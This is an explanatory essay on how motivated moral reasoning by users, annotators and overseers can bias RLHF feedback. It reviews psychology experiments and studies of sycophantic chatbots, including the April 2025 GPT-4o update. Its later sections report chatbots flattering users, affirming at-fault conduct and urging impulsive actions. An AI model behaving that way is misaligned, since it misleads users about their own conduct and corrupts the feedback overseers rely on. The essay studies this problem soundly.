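# Motivated moral reasoning in the human feedback used to train and oversee AI

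## How human moral judgments enter AI training, and what motivated reasoning is

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's opinions about which answers are better. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions to train the first model further. Many of the comparisons concern accuracy, clarity or tone, but some are moral. For example, if a user asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages, one answer may be blunt and the other forgiving. Whoever picks between them makes a moral judgment that can become training data.

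These moral judgments can be biased towards what suits the person making them. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people favour a conclusion they want while feeling that they are honestly looking for the truth. Motivated moral reasoning is the same process applied to what is right, wrong, fair or blameworthy.

### From a comparison to a training signal

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first produce a language model that can follow a user's requests. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers a judge preferred, and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

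RLHF is now only one part of how developers train a model after its initial training on text. For mathematics and code, they can often use a program that checks whether the answer is correct. No program can check whether somebody owed a friend an apology, so training on moral questions depends much more on preferences. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest systems is unknown. In constitutional AI, a model rates answers against written principles, but Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that somebody still has to choose those principles.

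The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same question, the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A, the blunt answer about the partner's messages, has a score of 2, and B, the forgiving one, has a score of 1. The formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

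In training, developers run this calculation in reverse, finding the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. The formula does not account for why the judges made those choices. If 73 of 100 judges pick the blunt answer, the best-fitting scores put it about one point ahead. If 23 of those 73 switch because the forgiving answer is more comfortable for them, the split becomes 50–50 and the gap disappears. If 46 switch, the forgiving answer leads by about one point, and the next stage of training pushes the language model towards it.

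The labels also contain less information than they appear to. Some early projects let judges rate how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a win or loss for training. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means only better than the alternative, so if both answers excuse the user, one of them is still labelled "chosen".

### Users, annotators and overseers

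Users give feedback in passing, by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. They judge whether an answer served them, and often they asked the question themselves, about their own conduct.

Companies pay people called annotators, usually through a data vendor, to compare or rate answers under written instructions. Annotators typically decide which of two answers better meets criteria such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Some also write the prompts for the answers they judge. Lambert credits the AI researcher John Schulman with asking whether one person should do both, because of the worry that this could encourage sycophancy, an AI's tendency to affirm a user's views or conduct when it should not. Separating the roles is hard in long conversations, because someone has to choose a reply before the next turn can begin.

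Overseers decide whether a system is safe or behaves acceptably, and so whether it is released to the public. They may work inside or outside the company that built it. Their verdicts need not be used to train a reward model, but they can allow the release of whatever behavior the reward model has produced.

Each of these judges may have a stake in the verdict, because it could affect their money, self-image, standing in a group, or how the AI will treat them later. The user who read the messages has self-image at stake in a way that a stranger paid to rate the same exchange does not.

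OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because trial users liked it, then began to withdraw it within days. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to launch, though this doesn't prove that users were reasoning from a motive, since they may simply have enjoyed a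 warm tone.

### The wish to be right and the wish for a particular answer

The standard psychological account of motivated reasoning, Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. Both goals work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. Someone who wants accuracy chooses those that seem most appropriate, and someone who wants a particular conclusion chooses those most likely to yield it.

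In the directional case, the person generally searches memory for facts and principles that support the conclusion they want, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it further. They accept the conclusion only if the resulting case looks good enough to persuade a dispassionate observer. They do not notice that they searched only part of what they know, or that they might have built the opposite case if they had wanted the opposite conclusion. The user who read the messages remembers the partner's odd behaviour that month and forgets the promise about privacy, so the forgiving answer seems to be the one that reflects an understanding of the situation.

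Kunda argues that people cannot believe whatever they like, and that strong contrary arguments often force them to accept unwelcome conclusions. People have more freedom to reach the conclusions they want when the information is ambiguous, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025). They also note that a person can want the truth and at the same time hope it will be pleasant, and that researchers usually reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the hope prevails.

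Some evidence suggests that encouraging judges to be accurate can reduce bias. In a simulated murder trial by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Kunda reviews, participants who knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their views relied less on whatever evidence came first. But participants in experiments of this type had no reason to prefer one verdict, so the results don't show how an accuracy goal affects someone who also wants a particular answer, or whether reminding judges to be accurate would be enough.

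*Motivated Moral Reasoning* (Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum, 2009) distinguishes two ways a directional goal can affect a moral judgment. It can change how accountable the actor seems, and it can change which moral principles the judge applies. The user might decide that jealousy left them little choice, or adopt the principle that partners should have no secrets.

Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, found that people applied different moral principles depending on who the victim was. They asked 88 students whether it was right to throw a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half of the students read that the man was named "Tyrone Payton" and half that he was "Chip Ellsworth III", names chosen to suggest a Black and a White American. Political liberals were more willing to say that the greater good justified the killing when the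 victim was Chip, while more conservative students showed no reliable difference. In a separate survey, 87% of students had said that a victim's race should not affect such judgments. Conservatives were more accepting of the unintended killing of civilians when the victims were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals showed no significant difference. These findings concern political motives, whereas experiments on self-interest test people who stand to gain personally from their judgments.

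### Carelessness, lying, disagreement and prior belief

Several other things can produce the same label as motivated reasoning, and they call for different responses.

A careless judge has no preferred conclusion and has not thought hard enough. More effort should help a careless judge, whereas a motivated one may use it to find a better justification for the conclusion they prefer. Careless errors can also lean in one direction rather than cancel out, so a lopsided set of ratings is not enough to establish a motive. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human ratings of AI behaviour and found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

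Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the judge believes the verdict they report. When Uhlmann and colleagues showed liberals both versions of a dilemma in turn, the bias appeared in the first answer, and the participants then stuck to the same principle in the second. This is only suggestive evidence that they believed their principle was a general one, since they may have just wanted to look consistent.

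People can sincerely disagree about a moral question without having a stake in the answer. For example, two annotators may differ over whether to tell a dying relative a painful truth. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts behaviour and fits the person's related attitudes. These signs are good checks against answers that people make up on the spot, but they are much weaker against motivated judgment, because a judge whose stake never changes can be consistently biased. A better test is whether the verdict would change if the other side benefited instead and the morally relevant facts stayed the same.

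Motivated reasoning is hardest to distinguish from the effect of prior beliefs. Critics in the 1970s argued that people might reach self-serving conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed, and the objection persists. Suppose the partner had once said, "look at my phone whenever you like". The user knows this and a stranger does not, so the user has a sound reason to rate the forgiving answer higher, but the resulting label is the same as one produced by motivated reasoning.

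Motivated reasoning is also hard to isolate in experiments. In a common design, two groups read the same description of a study's methods but opposite results, one politically welcome and one not, and then rate the study's quality. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that changing the results changes other things besides motivation, so a difference between the groups does not isolate the effect of motivation. Welcome results usually also fit what people already believe. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that asked participants separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, and hid the study's results from some of them. Wishes and prior beliefs both contributed to biased ratings. Even this design may not separate the two completely,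 since people can come to believe something because they want it to be true.

### What counts as a distortion

Calling a label distorted assumes a standard it should have matched, and developers do not agree on that standard. Coyne finds three accounts of the annotator's role in the technical literature, mostly unstated. On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence account, annotators help establish something independent of the designers, such as whether an answer is harmful or what the community finds offensive. On the authority account, annotators are a representative sample of the public and have some right to decide the question.

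Suppose a user asks whether freelance raters wrong their client by secretly having a chatbot do the work. The annotators judging the answers are freelance raters themselves, and most prefer the answer that calls this harmless. The company's designers, who buy such ratings, consider it cheating.

On the extension account, the labels are wrong because they depart from the designers' view. The company can find the fault by comparing the labels with ones the designers wrote themselves. The annotators' motive doesn't matter, since honest disagreement would be just as much of an error. The designers' own stake doesn't matter either, because an annotator who faithfully copied the designers' self-serving opinion would have done the job well.

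If the labels are meant to be evidence of whether the practice wrongs the client, the annotators' interest makes their labels less reliable, and the company's interest does the same to its own. Agreement among the annotators provides little reassurance because they have the same stake. This is a shared bias, an error that pushes many judges the same way, so averaging over more of them does not remove it. If the labels are meant to measure what the community thinks, they have the further problem of representing only one trade.

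On the authority account, it matters less if judges have a stake in the outcome. Voters may consider their own interests, and on this view perhaps annotators may too. Distortion would arise if the whole panel came from a single occupation, or if a company discarded the votes it disliked. Coyne still requires a ruling on what is "harmful" to be a reasonable view of harmfulness.

Coyne would use the extension account for matters of style, the evidence account for facts and community standards of offensiveness, and the authority account for political controversies. Much moral advice is hard to place in any of these categories. Developers cannot settle by collecting more labels whether annotators' moral judgments can be right or wrong by an independent standard, which is a question in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are.

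Developers have differed in how much they leave to annotators' own judgment. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they chose annotators partly by how well their judgments agreed with the researchers' own. Anthropic's researchers that year mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. The InstructGPT instructions told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne objects that this leaves it unclear whether they should apply company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. An annotator with something at stake could choose whichever interpretation suited them without breaking any instructions.

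## How strongly self-interest bends moral judgment in experiments

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much people's moral judgments shift when they stand to gain. The most dramatic results come from experiments in which people could favour themselves and then judged their own behaviour. Most participants took an unfair advantage, and many still thought fairly well of how they had behaved. The bias is smaller when people judge someone else whose wrongdoing benefits them, a situation closer to an annotator's work. In recent large experiments of this kind, a personal gain made ratings more lenient by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale.

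### Batson's coin

Daniel Batson studied moral hypocrisy, or appearing moral, to others or to oneself, without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates. Each student had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task was easy and offered a chance to win $30 in a raffle, and the other was dull and offered nothing. According to *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015), the experimenters left each participant alone to decide and told her that the other person would never know anyone had made a choice.

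In the first study the experimenters did not mention morality. Of the 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task, though only one later called this moral. On a scale from 1 (not morally right) to 9 (morally right), those who took the better task rated their choice 4.4 on average, while those who took the dull one rated theirs 8.4. The first group acted selfishly but judged their choice fairly honestly.

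The experimenters told new participants that people in an earlier run had thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, and gave them a coin to flip if they wanted. Half of the participants flipped it. About half of those who flipped should have gotten the better task by chance, but 90% did, the same share as among those who did not flip.

Nobody watched these flips, so the number of cheats is unknown, but it can be estimated. If half of the flippers won honestly and a fraction c of the losers took the better task anyway, then 0.5 + 0.5c = 0.9, so c = 0.8, or four out of five losers. The estimate is rough because the groups were small, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since ten honest flips produce nine or more wins only about 1% of the time.

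Flipping a coin changed how participants judged themselves. On a nine-point scale, those who flipped and got the better task rated their choice 7.11, while those who took it without flipping rated theirs 3.56. The other person got the dull task equally often in both groups.

Some of the flippers had won fairly and had good reason to rate themselves highly. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) tested whether these honest winners explained the result and found no evidence that they did. Sie gives the figures from a version in which the experimenters secretly observed the coin. Participants who flipped, lost and took the better task anyway rated their choice 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who never flipped. This gap of about 1.7 points is roughly half of what the first comparison suggests, and it is the better figure to use for cheats. The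 2002 studies also found no evidence for another explanation, that people cheated on the flip because they did not have the standard of fairness clearly enough in mind.

Other variations changed how people made the decision more than which task they took. When poor performance on a task could lead to electric shocks, only 30% used the coin, and everybody took the better task. When the experimenters said that the other participant would learn how the decision was made, 80% used the coin, but the division of tasks stayed the same.

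### Self-deception or keeping up appearances

Developers who collect feedback need to know whether people who make self-serving moral judgments believe them. Someone who only wants to look good may answer differently in private, but someone who has convinced themselves will give the same answer wherever and however a developer asks.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, considered two ways participants might deceive themselves. They might misread the coin, or they might avoid comparing what they did with what they thought was fair. The experimenters first labelled the two sides of the coin so that nobody could be confused about the result, but the outcomes still favoured the flippers as much as before. They then hung a mirror on the wall, a standard way of making people more self-aware, and the flippers' results became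 fair. This fits the second explanation, because the mirror made the comparison hard to avoid.

When the experimenters had not mentioned fairness beforehand, the mirror instead led participants to adjust their standards to match their behaviour. Some said that the most moral thing was to give oneself the better task, an answer that, according to Sie, nobody had given in earlier trials. More self-awareness therefore helped only when people already had a definite standard.

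In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson argues that hypocrisy cannot fully succeed without self-deception. Lönnqvist and colleagues, in *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?*, reach the opposite conclusion from four studies with 320 participants. They used a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. Participants were willing to let a supposedly fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This looks like planning, since someone who sincerely meant to be fair would have accepted a coin they could not manipulate. Hypocrisy also correlated with valuing conformity, which suggests that hypocrites care how others see them.

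The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than the two conclusions. Lönnqvist and colleagues found that people chose a convenient procedure in advance, whereas Batson asked people for ratings afterwards, when they may have come to believe in the procedure. But Batson's participants were also reporting to an experimenter, so a cheat who gives herself 5.56 may be trying to look moral in her rating as well. The coin studies show that people credit themselves for going through the motions of fairness, but they don't show how much of that credit is sincere.

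Some critics doubt that the participants did anything wrong. Sie compares them to someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up groceries and spots an expensive bracelet before a second helper arrives. Offering the latecomer an equal chance at it would be generous, but hardly anyone thinks it obligatory. *Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?* similarly argues that Batson's set-up, in which one person's gain is the other's loss, creates a conflict between two kinds of moral norm that observers can mistake for selfishness. This criticism is a good reply to the first study, where participants simply took the better task. It works less well for participants who flipped a coin, lost and took the better task anyway, because someone who felt entitled to that task had no need to flip.

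### Judging members of one's own group

In 2007, Valdesolo and DeSteno extended this kind of experiment from judgments of oneself to judgments of one's group. They reported that their 76 participants were more forgiving of a selfish choice when a member of their own group had made it, even though the groups were arbitrary and created for the experiment. If the result were reliable, it would worry anyone whose annotators share an employer, a nationality or even a team name.

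*Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) repeated the study online with 610 Americans. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* describes the procedure. Participants guessed how many dots were on a screen, and the researchers then randomly labelled them "overestimators" or "underestimators". After chatting in mixed groups of four, participants learned that they or someone else would assign either an eight-minute picture puzzle or 20 minutes of hard logic problems. The researchers excluded people who had volunteered for the harder task.

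Overall, participants thought that members of the other group had assigned the tasks about as fairly as they themselves or their own group had. Only those who identified strongly with their new group favoured their own side. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the replication as failed.

A second experiment replaced the arbitrary labels with political parties. The 606 Democrats and Republicans who took part judged the same kind of task assignment to be less fair when a political opponent had made it, regardless of how attached they were to their own party. When the researchers combined the two experiments, people did rate members of their own group as fairer overall.

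These results suggest that arbitrary group membership matters little unless people care about it, while political membership can affect judgments of conduct that has nothing to do with politics. A review by Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke (2020), *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements*, describes a study consistent with this. English and Polish participants judged decisions by members of both nations, and only those who were defensive about their national identity favoured their own. The political result is more relevant to AI feedback, because an answer can sound as though it comes from one political side even when the question is about, say, a quarrel between neighbours.

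### Judging a stranger whose wrongdoing pays

Annotators mostly judge other people's conduct, or an AI's account of it, so the research closest to their situation is on self-interest bias, the tendency to judge a wrongdoer more leniently when the wrong benefits the judge. Bocian and Wojciszke (2014), in *Self-Interest Bias in Moral Judgments of Others' Actions*, first tested it in a university library. A librarian broke the rules by waiving the fine for some students with overdue books while making others pay. Two minutes after leaving the library, students who had escaped the fine rated her decision as more moral than those who had paid.

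Waiving a fine is also merciful, so the students who benefited may have had a fair reason to approve of it. A laboratory experiment by the same researchers avoids this problem. Participants caught a partner cheating, and the experimenters varied only whether the cheating could win the participant an iPod. Those who stood to win judged the cheating less harshly.

Early laboratory experiments found fairly large effects. In two of them, each with 40 people, personal gain and moral judgment correlated at 0.39 and 0.26, which correspond to differences of roughly 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary from person to person.) Samples that small often overstate an effect, and this one was smaller in bigger studies. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (Lu, Miazek and Bocian, 2025) found baseline differences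 of 0.14 to 0.39 standard deviations. With differences of that size, a randomly chosen person who gained would give a more lenient rating than a randomly chosen person who did not about 54% to 61% of the time, where 50% means no bias.

Self-interest has a modest but reliable effect on moral judgment. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, found it across six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants. They expected the effect to grow when people had to answer quickly or do a second task at the same time, because people would have less capacity to correct a selfish first impression. They found no consistent sign of this, so these studies give little reason to expect that giving annotators more time per item would remove the bias.

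Self-interest biases some people's moral judgments more than others'. Bocian and Miazek (2026), in *Individual differences in the self-interest bias in moral and justice judgments*, asked 1,473 participants about an unfair division of money that benefited either them or somebody else. Greedier people showed more bias, and people more concerned with others' interests showed less. To the researchers' surprise, participants who scored higher on Moral Self, one measure of moral identity, also showed more bias. A company that selected annotators for how moral they considered themselves might therefore collect more biased feedback.

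Liking seems to explain much of the bias. When Bocian and Wojciszke made participants dislike the partner beforehand, those who gained from the cheating no longer judged it more leniently. Mood did not explain the effect, since watching someone cheat made people feel worse whether or not they profited. Bocian and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an actor working for the researchers copied the participant's facial expressions. Participants liked the actor more and rated the actor's moral character more highly, even though they gained nothing material from the mimicry. A chatbot that copies a user's tone and agrees with their politics may benefit in the same way, although these experiments did not test chatbots.

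People seem not to notice this bias in themselves. In a further experiment, Bocian and Wojciszke asked people to imagine the library scene and rate the librarian. Their ratings did not show the bias, and were harsher than those of students who had actually escaped a fine. In another study, participants who had profited from a confederate's cheating later entrusted as much of their own money to a cheat as to an honest person, which suggests that they believed their lenient verdict. Bocian and colleagues call that finding preliminary.

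Imagined gains can also affect moral judgment. Two of the studies by Lu and colleagues used written scenarios with imagined benefits and found differences of 0.39 and 0.25. These scenarios differed in many ways from the library case, so it is unclear why imagined gains affected people in one and not the other. Whatever the reason, a developer should not rely on annotators to predict how a stake would affect them.

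Bocian wrote or co-wrote nearly all of this research. The later studies are large and preregistered, which makes them considerably more credible, but replications by unconnected teams would make the range of effects more trustworthy.

### Choosing a principle to fit the verdict

Self-interest bias appears as a more lenient score. A judge can also reach a preferred verdict by changing the moral principle they apply, one of the two routes Ditto and colleagues describe. This would be harder to spot in feedback, because an annotator who writes "the greater good matters more here" has given a respectable reason.

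Uhlmann and colleagues followed their trolley experiment with one about a crowded lifeboat. They asked 176 students and members of the public whether it was right to throw a dying man overboard to save the rest. Liberals were again more willing to accept the sacrifice when the man's name suggested he was White. Yet 92% of the members of the public said they would have answered the same way if he had been of another race.

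Their third experiment gave 38 students both versions of the trolley dilemma. The students' two answers had a correlation of 0.98, so the bias in the first carried over almost perfectly to the second. A developer who shows each annotator both versions of a case may therefore see consistent answers and miss the bias. Comparing annotators who each saw only one version would reveal it.

The key statistical result in each of these three experiments only just passed the usual 5% threshold. Each had a p-value of about 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 3% of the time. The test in the third experiment also appears to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as independent evidence, which would make the result look stronger than it is.

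All three experiments compared liberals with conservatives, who differ in more than their motives. Uhlmann and colleagues therefore tried to change the motive, by bringing patriotism to mind for some participants and multiculturalism for others. The patriotic group was more willing to say that the greater good justified civilian deaths when American forces had killed Iraqis, but not when Iraqi forces had killed Americans. Random assignment makes this a better test of motive in principle, but psychologists have since struggled to reproduce many experiments that used such subtle prompts.

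So there is reason to think that people choose principles to suit their conclusions, but no dependable estimate of how often.

### Not looking

A person can also avoid an unwelcome moral judgment by not learning the fact that would support it. Dana, Weber and Kuang published the standard experiment on this in 2007. In the open version, a participant chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for a partner, or $5 for each of them. In the hidden version, she sees only her own payoffs. The partner's payoffs may be the same as before or swapped, in which case taking $6 is better for both of them. She can find out which with one click, at no cost.

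*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments where people could choose whether to learn how their decisions affected others. About 40% chose not to find out, and the option of staying ignorant reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. According to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by members of the team, 55% of people chose generously when they were given the facts, and 39% did when they had to ask for them.

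Some people who skip the click may be inattentive rather than looking for an excuse, and some would take the $6 whatever it did to their partner, so the information is of no use to them. The published figures allow a rough check on that last group. When everyone knows the facts, 55% choose generously. When people could choose whether to look, 60% looked and 64% of those chose generously, which is about 38% of all participants. The other 17 percentage points must come from people who would not have looked, so about four in ten of them would have been generous if someone had told them the facts.

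Inattention may explain some of those four in ten, but probably not all. People who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people whom the experimenters informed automatically. The two groups should have behaved alike if people skipped the click only through inattention. The gap shows that people who are willing to look also tend to be more generous, but it is too small to show that excuse-seeking is the main reason for staying ignorant.

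The size of the drop is the best-established number in this part of the literature. A similar choice can arise in feedback work. Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers to a landlord who wants to keep a tenant's deposit, and the tenant's side of the story is in an attachment. An annotator who rents out flats may find it convenient not to open the attachment, and any annotator paid by the item saves time by skipping it. A developer who puts the tenant's account on the main screen removes the choice in both cases.

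### From these experiments to ratings of an AI

Most of the experiments above asked people to judge other people. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, compared judgments of human and AI decision-makers in three experiments with 1,880 Americans. The decision-maker divided money in a way that benefited, harmed or did not affect the participant. Participants rated unfair decisions as fairer and more moral when they profited from them, whether the decision-maker was a human or an AI. The bias was weaker for AI, partly because participants liked it less and saw it as having less of a mind.

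That reduction may not carry over to chatbots. People have little reason to like an AI that divides a sum of money, but companies design chatbots to be pleasant to talk to. If liking drives the bias, it could be stronger for an assistant that a user talks to every day than for the decision-makers in these experiments.

People may also use an AI's involvement to excuse themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 people to imagine that a self-driving car had hit a pedestrian after either they or someone called Alex had set it to "Assertive" mode. Participants judged themselves slightly less harshly than Alex (−32.6 versus −36.0 on a scale from −50 to 50, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation). Those who imagined themselves as the owner also attributed more agency to the car. A user who has acted on a chatbot's advice and then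 asks whether they did wrong is in a similar position.

Feedback work differs from these experiments in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. Participants in the self-interest experiments usually had something obvious to gain, but many annotators do not in a given comparison. Participants also rated one person's act or character on a scale, while annotators often choose between two pieces of text that may differ in accuracy or writing quality. None of these experiments measured how a personal stake changes such a choice.

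A rough conversion is still possible using the earlier example of the partner's messages, in which 73 of 100 disinterested judges prefer the blunt answer to the forgiving one. If the strength of people's preference follows a bell curve, and a stake shifts everyone towards the forgiving answer by 0.14 to 0.39 standard deviations, the range Lu and colleagues found, then between 59 and 68 of 100 judges would still choose the blunt answer. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, the blunt answer's lead would fall from about one point to between 0.4 and 0.8.

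A bias of this size would therefore weaken a clear moral verdict without reversing it, but it could reverse a close one. At the lower end of the range, the forgiving answer would win if fewer than about 56 of 100 disinterested judges preferred the blunt one. At the upper end, it would win if fewer than about 65 did.

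## Users who rate advice about their own conduct

Participants in the self-interest experiments mostly judged other people, but a user who asks a chatbot whether they behaved well and then rates the answer is rating a judgment of themselves. Experiments show that people in this position prefer answers that take their side, but it is much less certain how much of that preference comes from their personal stake in the answer.

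### How often chatbots side with the user

The main study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 language models on three collections of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all 2,000 posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

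The main finding was that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, which would make the gap larger than a 49% relative increase. On the advice requests, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 points more, or about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly took a position, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model. When the researchers counted every reply, nearly all the models still endorsed the person's action more often than people did.

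Models vary widely around this average. On the Reddit posts, Gemini sided with the poster 18% of the time and Qwen 79%, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48% on a different test with somewhat newer models, so developers can evidently train a chatbot that seldom flatters.

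In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments established cause and effect but questioned the human baseline. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert advice may not reflect how people respond to each other in ordinary life, where they flatter too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that they had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They added that judgments from online crowdworkers gave similar results, and that close friends might give different ones.

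For anyone collecting feedback, uninvolved outsiders are the more useful comparison because they show what someone without the user's stake would decide. However, the outsiders in this part of the study judged the conduct, not the chatbots' answers.

### Imagined dilemmas

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes. The researchers had picked disputes in which Reddit blamed the poster and GPT-4o did not. Some participants read GPT-4o's original reply, which took their side. Others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in its own style to say they were in the wrong, using the human commenter's arguments.

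Participants who read the affirming reply felt more in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by 1.4 and 1.0 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read the affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

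They also rated the quality of the affirming reply about 9% higher in the first experiment and 15% higher in the second, trusted its source more, and were more inclined to come back with similar questions.

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, so that some sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. In the second, researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the dispute just as much.

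### Real conflicts

In the third experiment, participants discussed conflicts from their own lives with a chatbot. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the researchers recruited 1,713 people and kept those who could recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. The final 800 each had an eight-round conversation with a version of GPT-4o that had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

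The effects on participants' moral views were smaller than in the imagined dilemmas but in the same direction. Participants who used the affirming chatbot felt 1.0 point more in the right and 0.5 points less willing to make amends. They rated its answers 0.46 points (about 9%) higher in quality, and reported 8% more trust in its competence and 9% more in its morality. Their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher.

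Few participants seem to have noticed how one-sided their chatbot was. The affirming version raised the other person's point of view in fewer than one in ten of its messages. Yet in their written impressions, 7% of the participants who used it called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said so of the critical version. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, but an honest person who heard a view they already held would also call it objective.

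### Stake, warmth or sincere agreement

These experiments show that people prefer an answer that clears them to one that blames them. To find out how much of the preference comes from having a stake, researchers would need uninvolved people to rate the same answers, and Cheng and colleagues did not collect such ratings. The calculation would be simple:

effect of the stake = (users' preference for the affirming answer) − (outsiders' preference for it)

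In the live chats, users rated the affirming chatbot 0.46 points higher than the critical one. The published results are compatible with users' personal stake explaining some, none or more than all of that gap, depending on how outsiders would rate the same chats. If outsiders rated the affirming chatbot 0.2 points higher, the stake would explain 0.26 points, a little over half the gap. If they rated it 0.46 points higher, the stake would explain nothing. If they rated the critical chatbot 0.2 points higher, the stake would explain 0.66 points, because it would have offset that 0.2-point difference as well as producing the 0.46-point gap.

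A friendly tone probably explains little. It had no reliable effect on how participants rated the quality of the replies, and Cheng and colleagues cited this experiment when Meng suggested that less sycophantic chatbots might seem less empathetic. But the content of a reply can also be warm. "You did your best" is comforting even in a stiff tone, and the experiment could not separate that comfort from the verdict. Automated tests of sycophancy have a similar difficulty. *FIGS* (2026), a newer test, criticises an earlier one for counting warmth towards the sycophancy score.

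Sincere agreement could explain much more. For the live chats, the researchers looked for conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side. The critical chatbot then told every participant that they were in the wrong. Some of them had presumably behaved well, so they had good reason to rate it lower. In the imagined dilemmas, Reddit users had blamed the poster, but a reader could honestly think that judgment was too harsh.

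The imagined dilemmas are another reason for caution, because participants who pretended to be a stranger on Reddit preferred the affirming reply by about 9% in the first experiment, the same as people discussing their own conflicts. The people pretending had no reputation or friendship of their own to protect, so if protecting one's self-image were the main cause, real conflicts should have produced a larger gap. The comparison is loose because one group read a single reply and the other had a conversation. Lu and colleagues also found that imagined gains can bias people.

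The size of the gap also depends on how extreme the two answers were. Two candidate answers from the same chatbot will usually differ less than these did, so users' ratings of them should differ less too. The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear whether people were rewarding the affirming answer or punishing the critical one.

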